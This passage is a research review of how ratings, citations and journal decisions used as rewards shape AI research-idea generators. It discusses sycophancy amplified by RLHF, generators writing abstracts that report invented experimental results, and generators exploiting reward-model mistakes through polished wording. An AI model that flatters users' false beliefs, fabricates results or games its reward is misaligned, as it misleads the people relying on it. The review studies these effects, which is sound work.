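Sharma's raters favoured agreement by a few percentage points at most. Even a preference this small can matter, because developers use ratings to select answers, and selection favours whatever the highest-scoring answers have in common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for a model that writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Selection then changes the rate of agreement by

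$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. If the model never agrees with the mistake, A does not vary, so selection cannot make agreement more common.

The researchers then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The same procedure can therefore make a model more sycophantic on one topic and less so on another, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

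A simple model shows what this means for research ideas. Suppose each idea has a quality q and a congruence c with the rater's prior beliefs. Both vary independently from idea to idea, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following the bell curve. The rating is

$$r = q + \beta c$$

where β is the weight that the rater gives to congruence. With β = 0.5, a rater comparing two ideas prefers the more congruent one about 65% of the time, and with β = 1, 75% of the time.

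The generator proposes eight ideas and the developers keep the one with the highest rating. The best of eight draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a rater who looks only at quality gets a winner with q = 1.42. In general the winner averages

$$q = \frac{1.42}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}, \qquad c = \frac{1.42\,\beta}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

| Weight on congruence | Winner's quality | Winner's congruence |
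|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| β = 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With β = 0.5, quality falls by only about a tenth, but the ideas shift noticeably towards what the rater already believed. This shift grows with the number of ideas, even though the rater's bias stays the same. The top-rated of 64 ideas averages 1.05 on congruence.

The preference data give a rough idea of a realistic β. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.28. At that value, the winner of eight would average 1.37 on quality and 0.39 on congruence. This calculation makes the raters look better at judging quality than they are, because it counts everything else they respond to as quality.

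The same bias does more damage when the ideas differ little in quality, as the best grant proposals may, because it then accounts for more of the difference in their ratings. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 instead of 1, the ideas that a rater with β = 0.5 picks have an average quality of 0.50, when 0.71 was attainable, and an average congruence of 1.01.

Unlike picking a winner, training changes the ideas that the generator proposes next. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, an answer's probability rises exponentially with its reward. If the generator in this model is trained that way, it gains β points of congruence for each point of quality.

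### When the rater's beliefs are right

So far, congruence has been worth nothing. But a rater's beliefs may be sound, as they are about perpetual-motion machines, and an idea that fits them is then more likely to work. Let an idea's true worth be

$$w = q + \gamma c$$

where γ is how far the rater's beliefs track the truth. (It has nothing to do with the γ in Baccini and Hartmann's formula.) For a belief that rests on good evidence, γ is high, and for a belief that comes only from a wish, it is 0. The winner of eight then has this average worth:

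| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| β = 1 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 2.01 |
| Best attainable | 1.42 | 1.59 | 2.01 |

A rater with β = 1 picks ideas worth 1.01 if their beliefs are no guide to the truth (γ = 0), when 1.42 was attainable. If their beliefs track the truth fully (γ = 1), the same rater picks ideas worth 2.01, the best any rater could do, while a rater who ignored those beliefs would get only 1.42. So a generator conforms too much when β exceeds γ, not simply because raters give weight to congruence.

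*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's stated opinion can be valid evidence, so a chat assistant that changes its answer in response may be updating rationally. A doctor's view of a diagnosis, for example, should carry some weight. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy treats γ as 0.

### Agreeing with one user and conforming to what all raters share

Sycophancy usually means adjusting answers to the person asking, such as giving a supporter of the death penalty one answer and an opponent another. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for a model excessively mirroring a user's viewpoint. A generator can also learn the beliefs its raters share and then offer everyone the same hypotheses in line with those beliefs.

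Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the belief themselves. If the second reason matters much, ratings should be most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work this way, but nobody has yet isolated this effect. When a generator proposes a hypothesis unprompted, there may be no user's opinion to support, leaving only the rater's own beliefs to bias the rating.

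As with grant panels, adding raters does not remove the effect of beliefs they share. Suppose each rater has β = 1, and an idea's congruence for one rater correlates at 0.25 with its congruence for another. The average rating from a large panel is then q + 0.5s, where s is the idea's congruence with the shared beliefs. The highest-rated of eight ideas averages 1.27 on quality and 0.64 on s.

Experimenters can detect sycophancy towards one user by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes, as Sharma, Huang and Shapira all did in some form. This test will not detect conformity to shared beliefs, because a generator that conforms to them gives the same answer whoever is asking.

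Correcting the ratings is also harder for research ideas. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement. Their method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and a set of questions on which the user is known to be wrong. For research ideas, the right penalty in the model above is (β − γ)c. Developers could estimate β from the ratings if they also asked the raters about their prior beliefs. To find γ, they would have to test many of the hypotheses, including some that the raters disliked.

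## Idea generators rewarded for predicted citations

Testing many hypotheses is slow and expensive, and citations are a cheaper signal. They show which papers other researchers used, extended or disputed, and databases hold the counts for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these counts to train an idea generator without asking anyone to rate its ideas.

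They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they equate impact with a paper's expected citations over time. By this definition, a false hypothesis that many papers cite in order to dispute it has more impact than a true one that nobody cites.

### Training Scientific Judge on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category that came out at about the same time, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The two citation counts had to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, so papers with 100 and 75 citations could not be paired. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

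A language model then read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of both papers, reasoned about them, and named the one it expected to have more citations. It answered eight times for each pair. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Tong and colleagues trained eight versions of the resulting model, Scientific Judge, from different starting models.

In the tests, each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to choose correctly both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. These are the percentages for two of the models, which have 4 and 30 billion parameters:

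| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same fields as in training | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Main test after training on computer science only | 58.1 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 76.4 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |

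GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the main test, so the larger Scientific Judge is only just ahead of it.

The improvement on later papers is convincing. Both models gained about 12 points even on papers that appeared after the starting models' public release, so those papers cannot have been in the original training data. The evidence for other fields is more mixed. Models trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, but the biology test had just 160 pairs, and the larger model's gain there amounts to nine pairs.

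Scientific Judge's high scores on conference reviews come from easy cases. Tong and colleagues dropped the half of papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average rating. A paper that breaks with its field seems especially likely to divide reviewers, so the test gives little evidence of how Scientific Judge evaluates such papers.

Scientific Judge can also be right for reasons unrelated to the ideas in a paper. In one published example, it correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would have more citations than a paper on extracting structured information from text. Its reasoning included Google's brand and the media attention such reports receive. Reputation doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because the two models in the table still improved by at least 8 points on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked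 to the same computer scientist.

### Using the judge to reward Scientific Thinker

Scientific Thinker is the idea generator. Its prompt contains the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 (the seed paper) and asks for a follow-up idea with high potential impact, in the form of a new title and abstract. The generator writes eight ideas for each seed paper, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with each of the others. The reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

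$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

G is the number of ideas, and s is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71. The reward is purely relative, so the best of eight bad ideas can still earn the full reward.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared the trained generator's idea with one that the untrained generator had proposed for the same seed paper. Like Scientific Judge, each model predicted which of the two would have the higher citation count, and the majority prediction decided the winner. No person judged or tested the ideas.

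The larger of two trained generators won 81.5% of these comparisons, and the smaller 76.5%. The figures were almost the same for seed papers from later in 2025. Learning from citations explains only part of this success, because the larger generator still won 73.0% when Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with the model it was trained from. Much of the gain may come from learning what language models in general rate as promising.

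They also compared the larger generator's ideas with ideas from the three judges. Its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after, but it still lost most of its contests with Gemini 3 Pro. Each judge voted in contests that included its own ideas.

Tong and colleagues defend their judges by reporting that the majority vote picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But published papers describe completed work, while Scientific Thinker writes abstracts in the style of a finished paper, reporting results of experiments that were never run. One seed paper, for example, had found that a common way of training models to reason mostly amplifies what they can already do. The trained generator proposed a bonus for exploring answers the model is uncertain about, and its abstract claimed that this had recovered correct answers previously out of reach.

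The untrained generator also invented results, so inventing results does not by itself give either generator an advantage. But research has found that model reviewers favour confident wording, so a generator could win more comparisons by claiming greater success. Tong and colleagues did not test for this, and they acknowledge that without experiments their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

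### Training on journals' decisions

Journals' publication decisions are another record of a community's judgement. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a measure because they take years to build up, depend on authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and are unknown when someone decides whether to pursue an idea. They instead trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an article.

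The articles came from eight social sciences. Each was reduced to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the pitches on which they did not tie, compared with 59.2% for the best trained model. This does not establish that the model judges ideas better, because it was trained on 4,479 labelled examples of what each tier publishes, and the benchmark counts editors as wrong whenever they give a low rating to an idea that a top journal accepted. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not as the true quality of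 the work.

The tier also reflects more than the idea, because editors and referees saw the results, and Mahoney's experiment suggests that results influence their verdicts. Every pitch came from a published article, so the models were given no ideas that had failed to get into a journal.

What the models learn depends partly on when their training articles were published. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on management articles from 2025 or later, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older work placed about 50% too many articles in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. The accuracy figures measure how often the models match journals' decisions. Gong and colleagues trained only evaluators, but a developer could use such an evaluator to reward an idea generator, as with Scientific Judge.

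### Whether predicted citations favour the ruling paradigm

Researchers cite a paper only when they write about related subjects. If the paper joins an active line of research, many people are already writing papers that could cite it, but if it departs from the paradigm, its readers may have to change what they work on before they cite it.

Suppose 200 papers a year appear in an active line of research and a tenth of them cite paper A, giving it 20 citations a year. Paper B opens a new question and receives 3 citations in its first year, then twice as many each year as the year before.

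| Years since publication | Total citations of A | Total citations of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 9 |
| 5 | 100 | 93 |
| 6 | 120 | 189 |

A reward model trained on citation counts after two years learns to prefer A, and one trained on counts after six years learns to prefer B. Tong and colleagues define impact without a time limit, but their papers from 2024 had at most about two years to collect citations. Pairs of older papers have longer citation histories, so Scientific Judge could have learned something from them about papers that gain citations slowly. But it could only learn which departures from the paradigm succeeded in the past, and those ideas have often since become part of the paradigm.

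The choice of seed papers adds to the pressure. They were highly cited within a year or so of publication, so the generator starts from active lines of research, although its prompt allows it to propose entirely new problems. The judges' reasons suggest the same pressure. GLM-5 preferred the bonus for uncertain answers to a rival idea that altered the model before training. One reason it gave was that researchers tend to adopt and cite changes like the bonus sooner. It favoured another idea partly for its "alignment with current research trends". These are only a few examples selected by Tong and colleagues, but the reasons are sensible for someone trying to predict citations.

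However, citations also reward some departures from prevailing views, such as the papers by outsiders who entered a field after an eminent scientist's death. Researchers also cite work they hope to refute.

Second, a community's preferences carry information. Researchers who have worked on a problem for decades know many approaches that have failed, and a generator should learn to avoid them. In the selection model above, weighting congruence does harm only when the weight exceeds the extent to which the beliefs track the truth. Scientific Judge improved in mathematics and physics after training on computer science alone, which suggests that it learned more than one field's beliefs, although it may have learned something as general as a preference for widely applicable methods.

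Even if both replies are right, the reward could still favour the paradigm too strongly. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how conventional Scientific Thinker's ideas were before and after training, and then test some of them. Tong and colleagues did neither. Other researchers have compared ideas with published work, but the models they studied were not trained on predicted citations.

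### How closely models' proposals resemble later papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six language models search the literature of four areas of AI and computing research, as it stood at the end of 2025, and write more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with the papers that the same communities published in 2026.

A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on parts such as the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Since researchers do not all have the same ideas either, Zhong and colleagues used the agreement among the 2026 papers as the human level. The models reached about 26% of this level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. In machine learning systems, the shares of 2026 papers with a match on each part were:

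| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 12.1% | 23.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

These figures are for agents that had an assigned topic and could read one another's proposals. The comparison favours the human papers, because there were over 5,000 of them in this area and only 300 proposals in each group. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups to match the number of human papers, agreement rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

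The models came much closer to human papers in their choice of direction. In research on automating science, DeepSeek's agents covered nearly all the tasks and methods that human papers used, but only about half of the combinations. Even within a shared direction, the approaches often differed. For example, some language models contain many components called experts, and a router activates only a few at a time. Fetching experts that are not in memory is slow. To address this, a 2026 paper retrained the router to favour recently used experts, while one proposal left the model unchanged and predicted which experts to fetch early.

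These comparisons measure conformity. A good idea that the community has not yet had scores no better than a bad one. To assess quality, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were:

| | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2026 | 75 | 71 | 49 |
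| Proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Proposals that matched none | 61 | 47 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers did rate them lower than the matched proposals on feasibility and expected success, but almost the same overall. The ratings of expected success are forecasts, since nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers share many of their community's prior beliefs, so a proposal that contradicts those beliefs would seem unlikely to succeed even if it were right. Hiding the source did not work well either, because reviewers correctly identified the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of them.

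The differences between models are also evidence against treating conformity as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest of the six, 46.9. This evidence is tentative because each model had only 16 rated proposals.

### The kinds of idea that models favour

A generator can also produce a narrow range of ideas without agreeing with anyone in particular. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of these works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and generated ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

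Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out mainly to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas. Another 5.1% of human ideas relied mainly on combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% for the models. Researchers replaced a component, or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one, more often than the models did. Letting the models reason at greater length widened the difference in both cases that Chen and colleagues tried.

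The task may explain some of the difference. The prompt gave the models several papers and told them to find gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. The human authors had not started from such a list, because Chen and colleagues worked backwards from the finished paper. But Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they tried other prompts.

This comparison does not measure quality or conformity to a community's beliefs. An idea that combines two literatures may overturn an assumption they share, while an idea that replaces one component may leave the paradigm unchanged. But the comparison suggests that a generator starts with a limited range of ideas for a reward to select from. If few of them challenge an assumption, even a reward that favored such challenges would have few to reinforce.

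### Judges' scores and later impact

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) checked model judges' ratings against what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them after searching literature from before June 2023. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality.

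Each later paper has an impact value

$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v$$

where c is its citation count, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the papers, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest value among the papers that closely resemble it, or 0 if there are none.

The ideas that drew on earlier literature averaged 0.297 on this score and the others 0.119, but the judge's overall ratings of the two groups were nearly equal (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the literature-based ideas, the score correlated negatively with the judge's ratings of novelty (−0.29) and expected impact (−0.22). Jiang warns that training generators to maximize such judges' ratings could produce ideas that sound impressive but have little substance.

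These correlations are weak and come from one judge model, which rated ideas one at a time, so they do not show that the three judges in the Scientific Thinker experiments were wrong. The timing is also flawed because Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past Jiang's literature cutoff, and may have included some of the "future" papers.

HindSight mostly measures how well an idea conforms to later research, with some weight on impact. The median literature-based idea scored 0.403, which is about what an idea earns for resembling a paper at a leading conference that has hardly any citations by the scale's standard. The software compares ideas with papers mainly by topic, so an idea could match a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. Some of the negative correlation with novelty is expected, because an idea unlike anything researchers later published scores 0, whether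 it was foolish or ahead of its time.

Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a consequence of measuring whether ideas anticipate real research. The bias would matter more if developers followed his suggestion to optimise generators for the score, because a generator trained that way would get no reward for a sound hypothesis that its field ignored for 30 months.

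## Idea generators rewarded by one researcher's ratings

Citation counts and journal decisions combine many people's judgements, so they cannot show whether a generator learns a particular rater's views. Testing that requires training a separate generator for each rater and comparing them. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIGER* (Tailored Idea GEnerator for Research) for two PhD researchers and three language models. The system is meant to propose ideas that one researcher will like. A developer who wanted good ideas for everyone might regard this tailoring as a fault.

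### A reward model for each rater

Gu and colleagues took 400 requests for research ideas that people had sent to a service called Hypogenic AI. The requests covered subjects from machine learning and biology to law and the humanities. Five language models of very different strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote one idea per request.

All five raters scored all 2,000 ideas without knowing which model had written them. The PhD researchers gave each idea one rating, from −2 (strong dislike) to 2 (strong liking). The three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave each idea seven scores from 0 to 100 for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement, which were added up.

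Gu and colleagues then trained five reward models, one on each rater's scores. Each learned to predict the scores themselves and the order of the five ideas for a request. For the order, the training converts the ratings y into target shares:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\,y_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{\,y_k/T}}, \qquad T = 0.5$$

An idea rated one point higher than another gets a share about 7.4 times as large. If a PhD researcher rated the five ideas 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the top-rated idea would get 86% and the second 12%, so the reward model learns mostly to recognise the researcher's favourite.

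The researchers trained the reward models on 320 requests and tested them on the other 80. The test was to say which of two ideas a rater had scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time. Each row shows how well the five reward models predicted one rater (in %):

| Rater to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
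| Terra | **77.4** | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | **91.9** | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | **91.7** | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | **76.6** | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | **80.0** |

The reward model trained on a rater's own scores always predicted that rater best, but sometimes only by a small margin. PhD 1's reward model beat PhD 2's by 1.9 points on PhD 1's ratings, or at most 15 of the 800 possible pairs. Gu and colleagues had also used these 80 requests to select the version of each reward model that best matched its own rater, which gives the matched model a small advantage.

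The larger difference is between people and language models. A reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2's ratings worse than guessing would. Some of this gap may come from the inputs, because only the reward models for the language models were given a literature review. Still, a developer who replaces a human rater with a language model may be training a generator on quite different preferences.

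### Training the generators

Each generator started as a copy of Qwen3-8B and wrote eight ideas per request. Another language model then rewrote the ideas in plain wording without changing their content. The rater's reward model scored the rewritten versions so that the generator could not raise its score just by sounding confident, as authors can with model reviewers.

A further model, the quality judge, gave each original idea between 0 and 4 points for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward was

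$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

Here s<sub>taste</sub> is the rater's predicted score, s<sub>d</sub> is the mark on each of the five qualities, and the last two terms penalise badly formatted and overlong answers. As with Scientific Thinker, training used each idea's reward relative to the rewards of the other ideas for the same request.

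When a generator is trained on a PhD researcher's ratings, one more point in the researcher's predicted rating offsets a loss of four quality points. An idea with a predicted rating of 1 can therefore earn a higher reward than one with a predicted rating of 0, even if the quality judge scores it three points lower. The judge's scores also depend on assumptions about which problems matter and which methods will work, so the generator learns from those assumptions as well as from the researcher's ratings.

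In one published example, the request was for ideas about creating simulated environments in which language models learn to use tools. The untrained generator proposed a broad system with changing conditions and several agents. The generator trained on Haiku's ratings proposed comparing environments where explicit rules determine how conditions change with environments where a language model does. Many raters would welcome a clearer comparison whatever answer they expected, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that an idea agrees with the rater's beliefs.

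### Whether raters preferred the ideas

To check the generators against the raters themselves, Gu and colleagues showed each rater pairs of ideas for the same request, one from the rater's own generator and one from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The last column gives the probability of at least this many wins if the rater had chosen at random:

| Rater | Own generator preferred | Probability by chance |
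|---|---|---|
| Terra | 46 of 76 (60.5%) | 4% |
| Gemini | 52 of 76 (68.4%) | 0.1% |
| Haiku | 43 of 76 (56.6%) | 15% |
| PhD 1 | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 10% |
| PhD 2 | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 29% |

Only Gemini's preference is well beyond chance. The PhD researchers' results are compatible with no preference, even when combined (36 of 60). GPT-4.1 is also a weak baseline in 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written a fifth of the rated ideas, would have been a stronger one.

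These comparisons can't separate a better generator from a more personal one. For that, Gu and colleagues had the three language models compare one another's generators on 30 requests, with the ideas in neutral wording:

| Judge | Own generator against Terra's | Against Gemini's | Against Haiku's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | – | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Gemini | 29 of 30 | – | 19 of 30 |
| Haiku | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 | – |

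Each judge preferred its own generator overall in every comparison, and the mismatched generators won only 52 of 180 matchups. Gemini and Haiku each favoured their own generator, but if one generator had better ideas, both judges should have favoured it. The generators had therefore learned something specific to their raters.

The reward models for Gemini and Haiku were almost interchangeable, as each predicted the other's rater to within about a point of how well it predicted its own. Yet each judge chose its own generator over the other's in 19 of 30 cases (63%). Training may have enlarged small differences between the raters, as selection does in the simple model of ratings above, but the evidence is only suggestive because two results of 19 out of 30 are not far beyond chance.

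The two PhD researchers never compared each other's generators. This would have been the most interesting comparison, because their reward models were also similar, at least on PhD 1's ratings. Such comparisons, like the tests for sycophancy, cannot detect beliefs that all the raters share.

### What the taste reward contributed

Gu and colleagues also retrained Terra's generator with one part of the reward missing, and asked Terra to compare the results with the full version:

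| Missing part | Full version preferred |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (90.8%) |
| Terra's reward model | 51 of 76 (67.1%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59.2%) |

The reward model clearly helped, but the quality judge mattered more. Without the quality judge, the generator was rewarded almost entirely for Terra's predicted approval, yet Terra usually preferred the full version's ideas to this generator's. A generator trained to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Gu and colleagues mention polished descriptions and repackaged literature as ways of doing so. The advantage of neutral rewriting is small enough to be chance.

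Terra also preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original Qwen3-8B's in 60 of 76 pairs. The result was the same when the original model wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the best, so training was apparently needed to produce ideas that Terra liked better. A single language model judged all these tests, so they are weak evidence of how much the taste reward would contribute if a person judged the ideas.

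### Seven quantum researchers

Rating 2,000 ideas takes a lot of a scientist's time. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a researcher's taste from 15 choices. They trained a system to predict which proposal a researcher will choose, not to generate ideas. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals and stated how confident they were. Fan and colleagues used 15 pairs for learning and the other 10 for testing.

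In this system a language model first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. The scores are the same for all researchers, who differ in how they weigh them. The preference for proposal A over proposal B is

$$U = \sum_k w_k \left(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\right) + \text{rules}$$

where s<sub>k</sub> is a proposal's score on criterion k and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight that the researcher gives it. The system predicts A if U is positive. Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and B scores 1 and 3. A researcher with weights of 1 for novelty and 0.5 for generality gets U = 1 and prefers A. One with the opposite weights gets U = −1 and prefers B, although both accept the same scores. The rules adjust the result for particular kinds of proposal.

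Because each researcher makes so few choices, the system starts from "population" weights and rules, then adapts them to the researcher. The population here is a panel of three language models, which judged pairs of proposals after seeing how the finished research had turned out and how often others had cited it. The panel's judgements are the models' interpretation of how the field received the work, and are not based on a survey of physicists.

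| Version | Accuracy on the real researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| Population only | .680 |
| With personal weights | .679 |
| With personal weights and rules | .693 |

The accuracy measure gives more weight to choices the researchers were sure of. There were only 70 test pairs, so if all pairs counted equally, one more correct prediction would add .014, which is about the gain from personalisation.

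The average doesn't show how much individual researchers disagreed. Two of them, U04 and U05, judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. A population model gives everyone the same prediction, so it must be wrong about one of them on each of those five. The personal models were right about both researchers on three of the five. Switching to personal models raised the number of correct predictions from 4 to 8 for U04 but lowered it from 7 to 6 for U05.

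The starting model still mattered after the 15 choices. When Fan and colleagues replaced their population model with Scientific Judge, the model trained on citations, accuracy after personalisation was .644. Much of the behaviour of a system that seems personal can therefore come from preferences it learned elsewhere.

The study has two limitations that matter for prior beliefs. First, Fan and colleagues made the proposals by rewriting the results of published papers as aims. Some of the papers are well known, so a specialist might recognise one and know how it turned out. Second, the system treats every disagreement as a difference in weights or rules. It gives a proposal the same scores for both U04 and U05, so it can't record that U04 expects a proposed algorithm to fail and U05 expects it to work.

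### How far experts agree about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked more closely at why researchers disagree. Their benchmark, developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tests whether language models can predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6.

To build it, Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The researchers' preferences between two proposals were then compared with those of people who had not been in the same discussion:

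| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experts' first opinions barely predicted what other experts would prefer, since chance alone would produce agreement half the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it left a smaller group of confident judgements that others tended to share. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only for pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 77%, but this figure applies to clear cases, not to research proposals in general. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts.

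The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, matched the verdicts on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Five models also scored which proposal in each pair was more important. These scores correlated strongly with the models' own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). This again suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for a particular human rater.

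Baig and colleagues also showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped some models and not others. The models often used shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked. One model concluded that one researcher marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data. A reward model trained on one person's ratings could take the same shortcut, and a generator trained with it would then avoid a technique that the person had disliked only in a few weak proposals.

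Agreement looks much higher in *TIGER*, where a reward model trained on one PhD researcher's judgements predicted the other's order about 75% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the ideas probably differ too. Those in *TIGER* came from models of very unequal strength, whereas the proposals that Baig and colleagues used had survived several rounds of filtering. When ideas are close in quality, as the best grant proposals are, ratings depend more on the raters' own views. This will happen more often once a generator has learned to write consistently competent ideas.

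### Differences of belief and differences of interest

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
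| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 18% |

The classification is rough, but it separates differences in belief from differences in priorities, which a single rating combines. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, at least one of them is wrong, and an experiment could show which. If one cares more about novelty and the other about feasibility, neither has to be wrong. A generator that adapts to each researcher's priorities helps them find work that suits them, but one that adapts to their beliefs gives them ideas based on what they already expect.

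Two researchers might both give the idea about tool-use environments a high rating of 2, one because they want to know whether explicit rules help, whatever the answer, and the other because they are sure that explicit rules help. The reward model receives only the rating. Later, the first researcher might welcome an idea that predicts the opposite, while the second would not.

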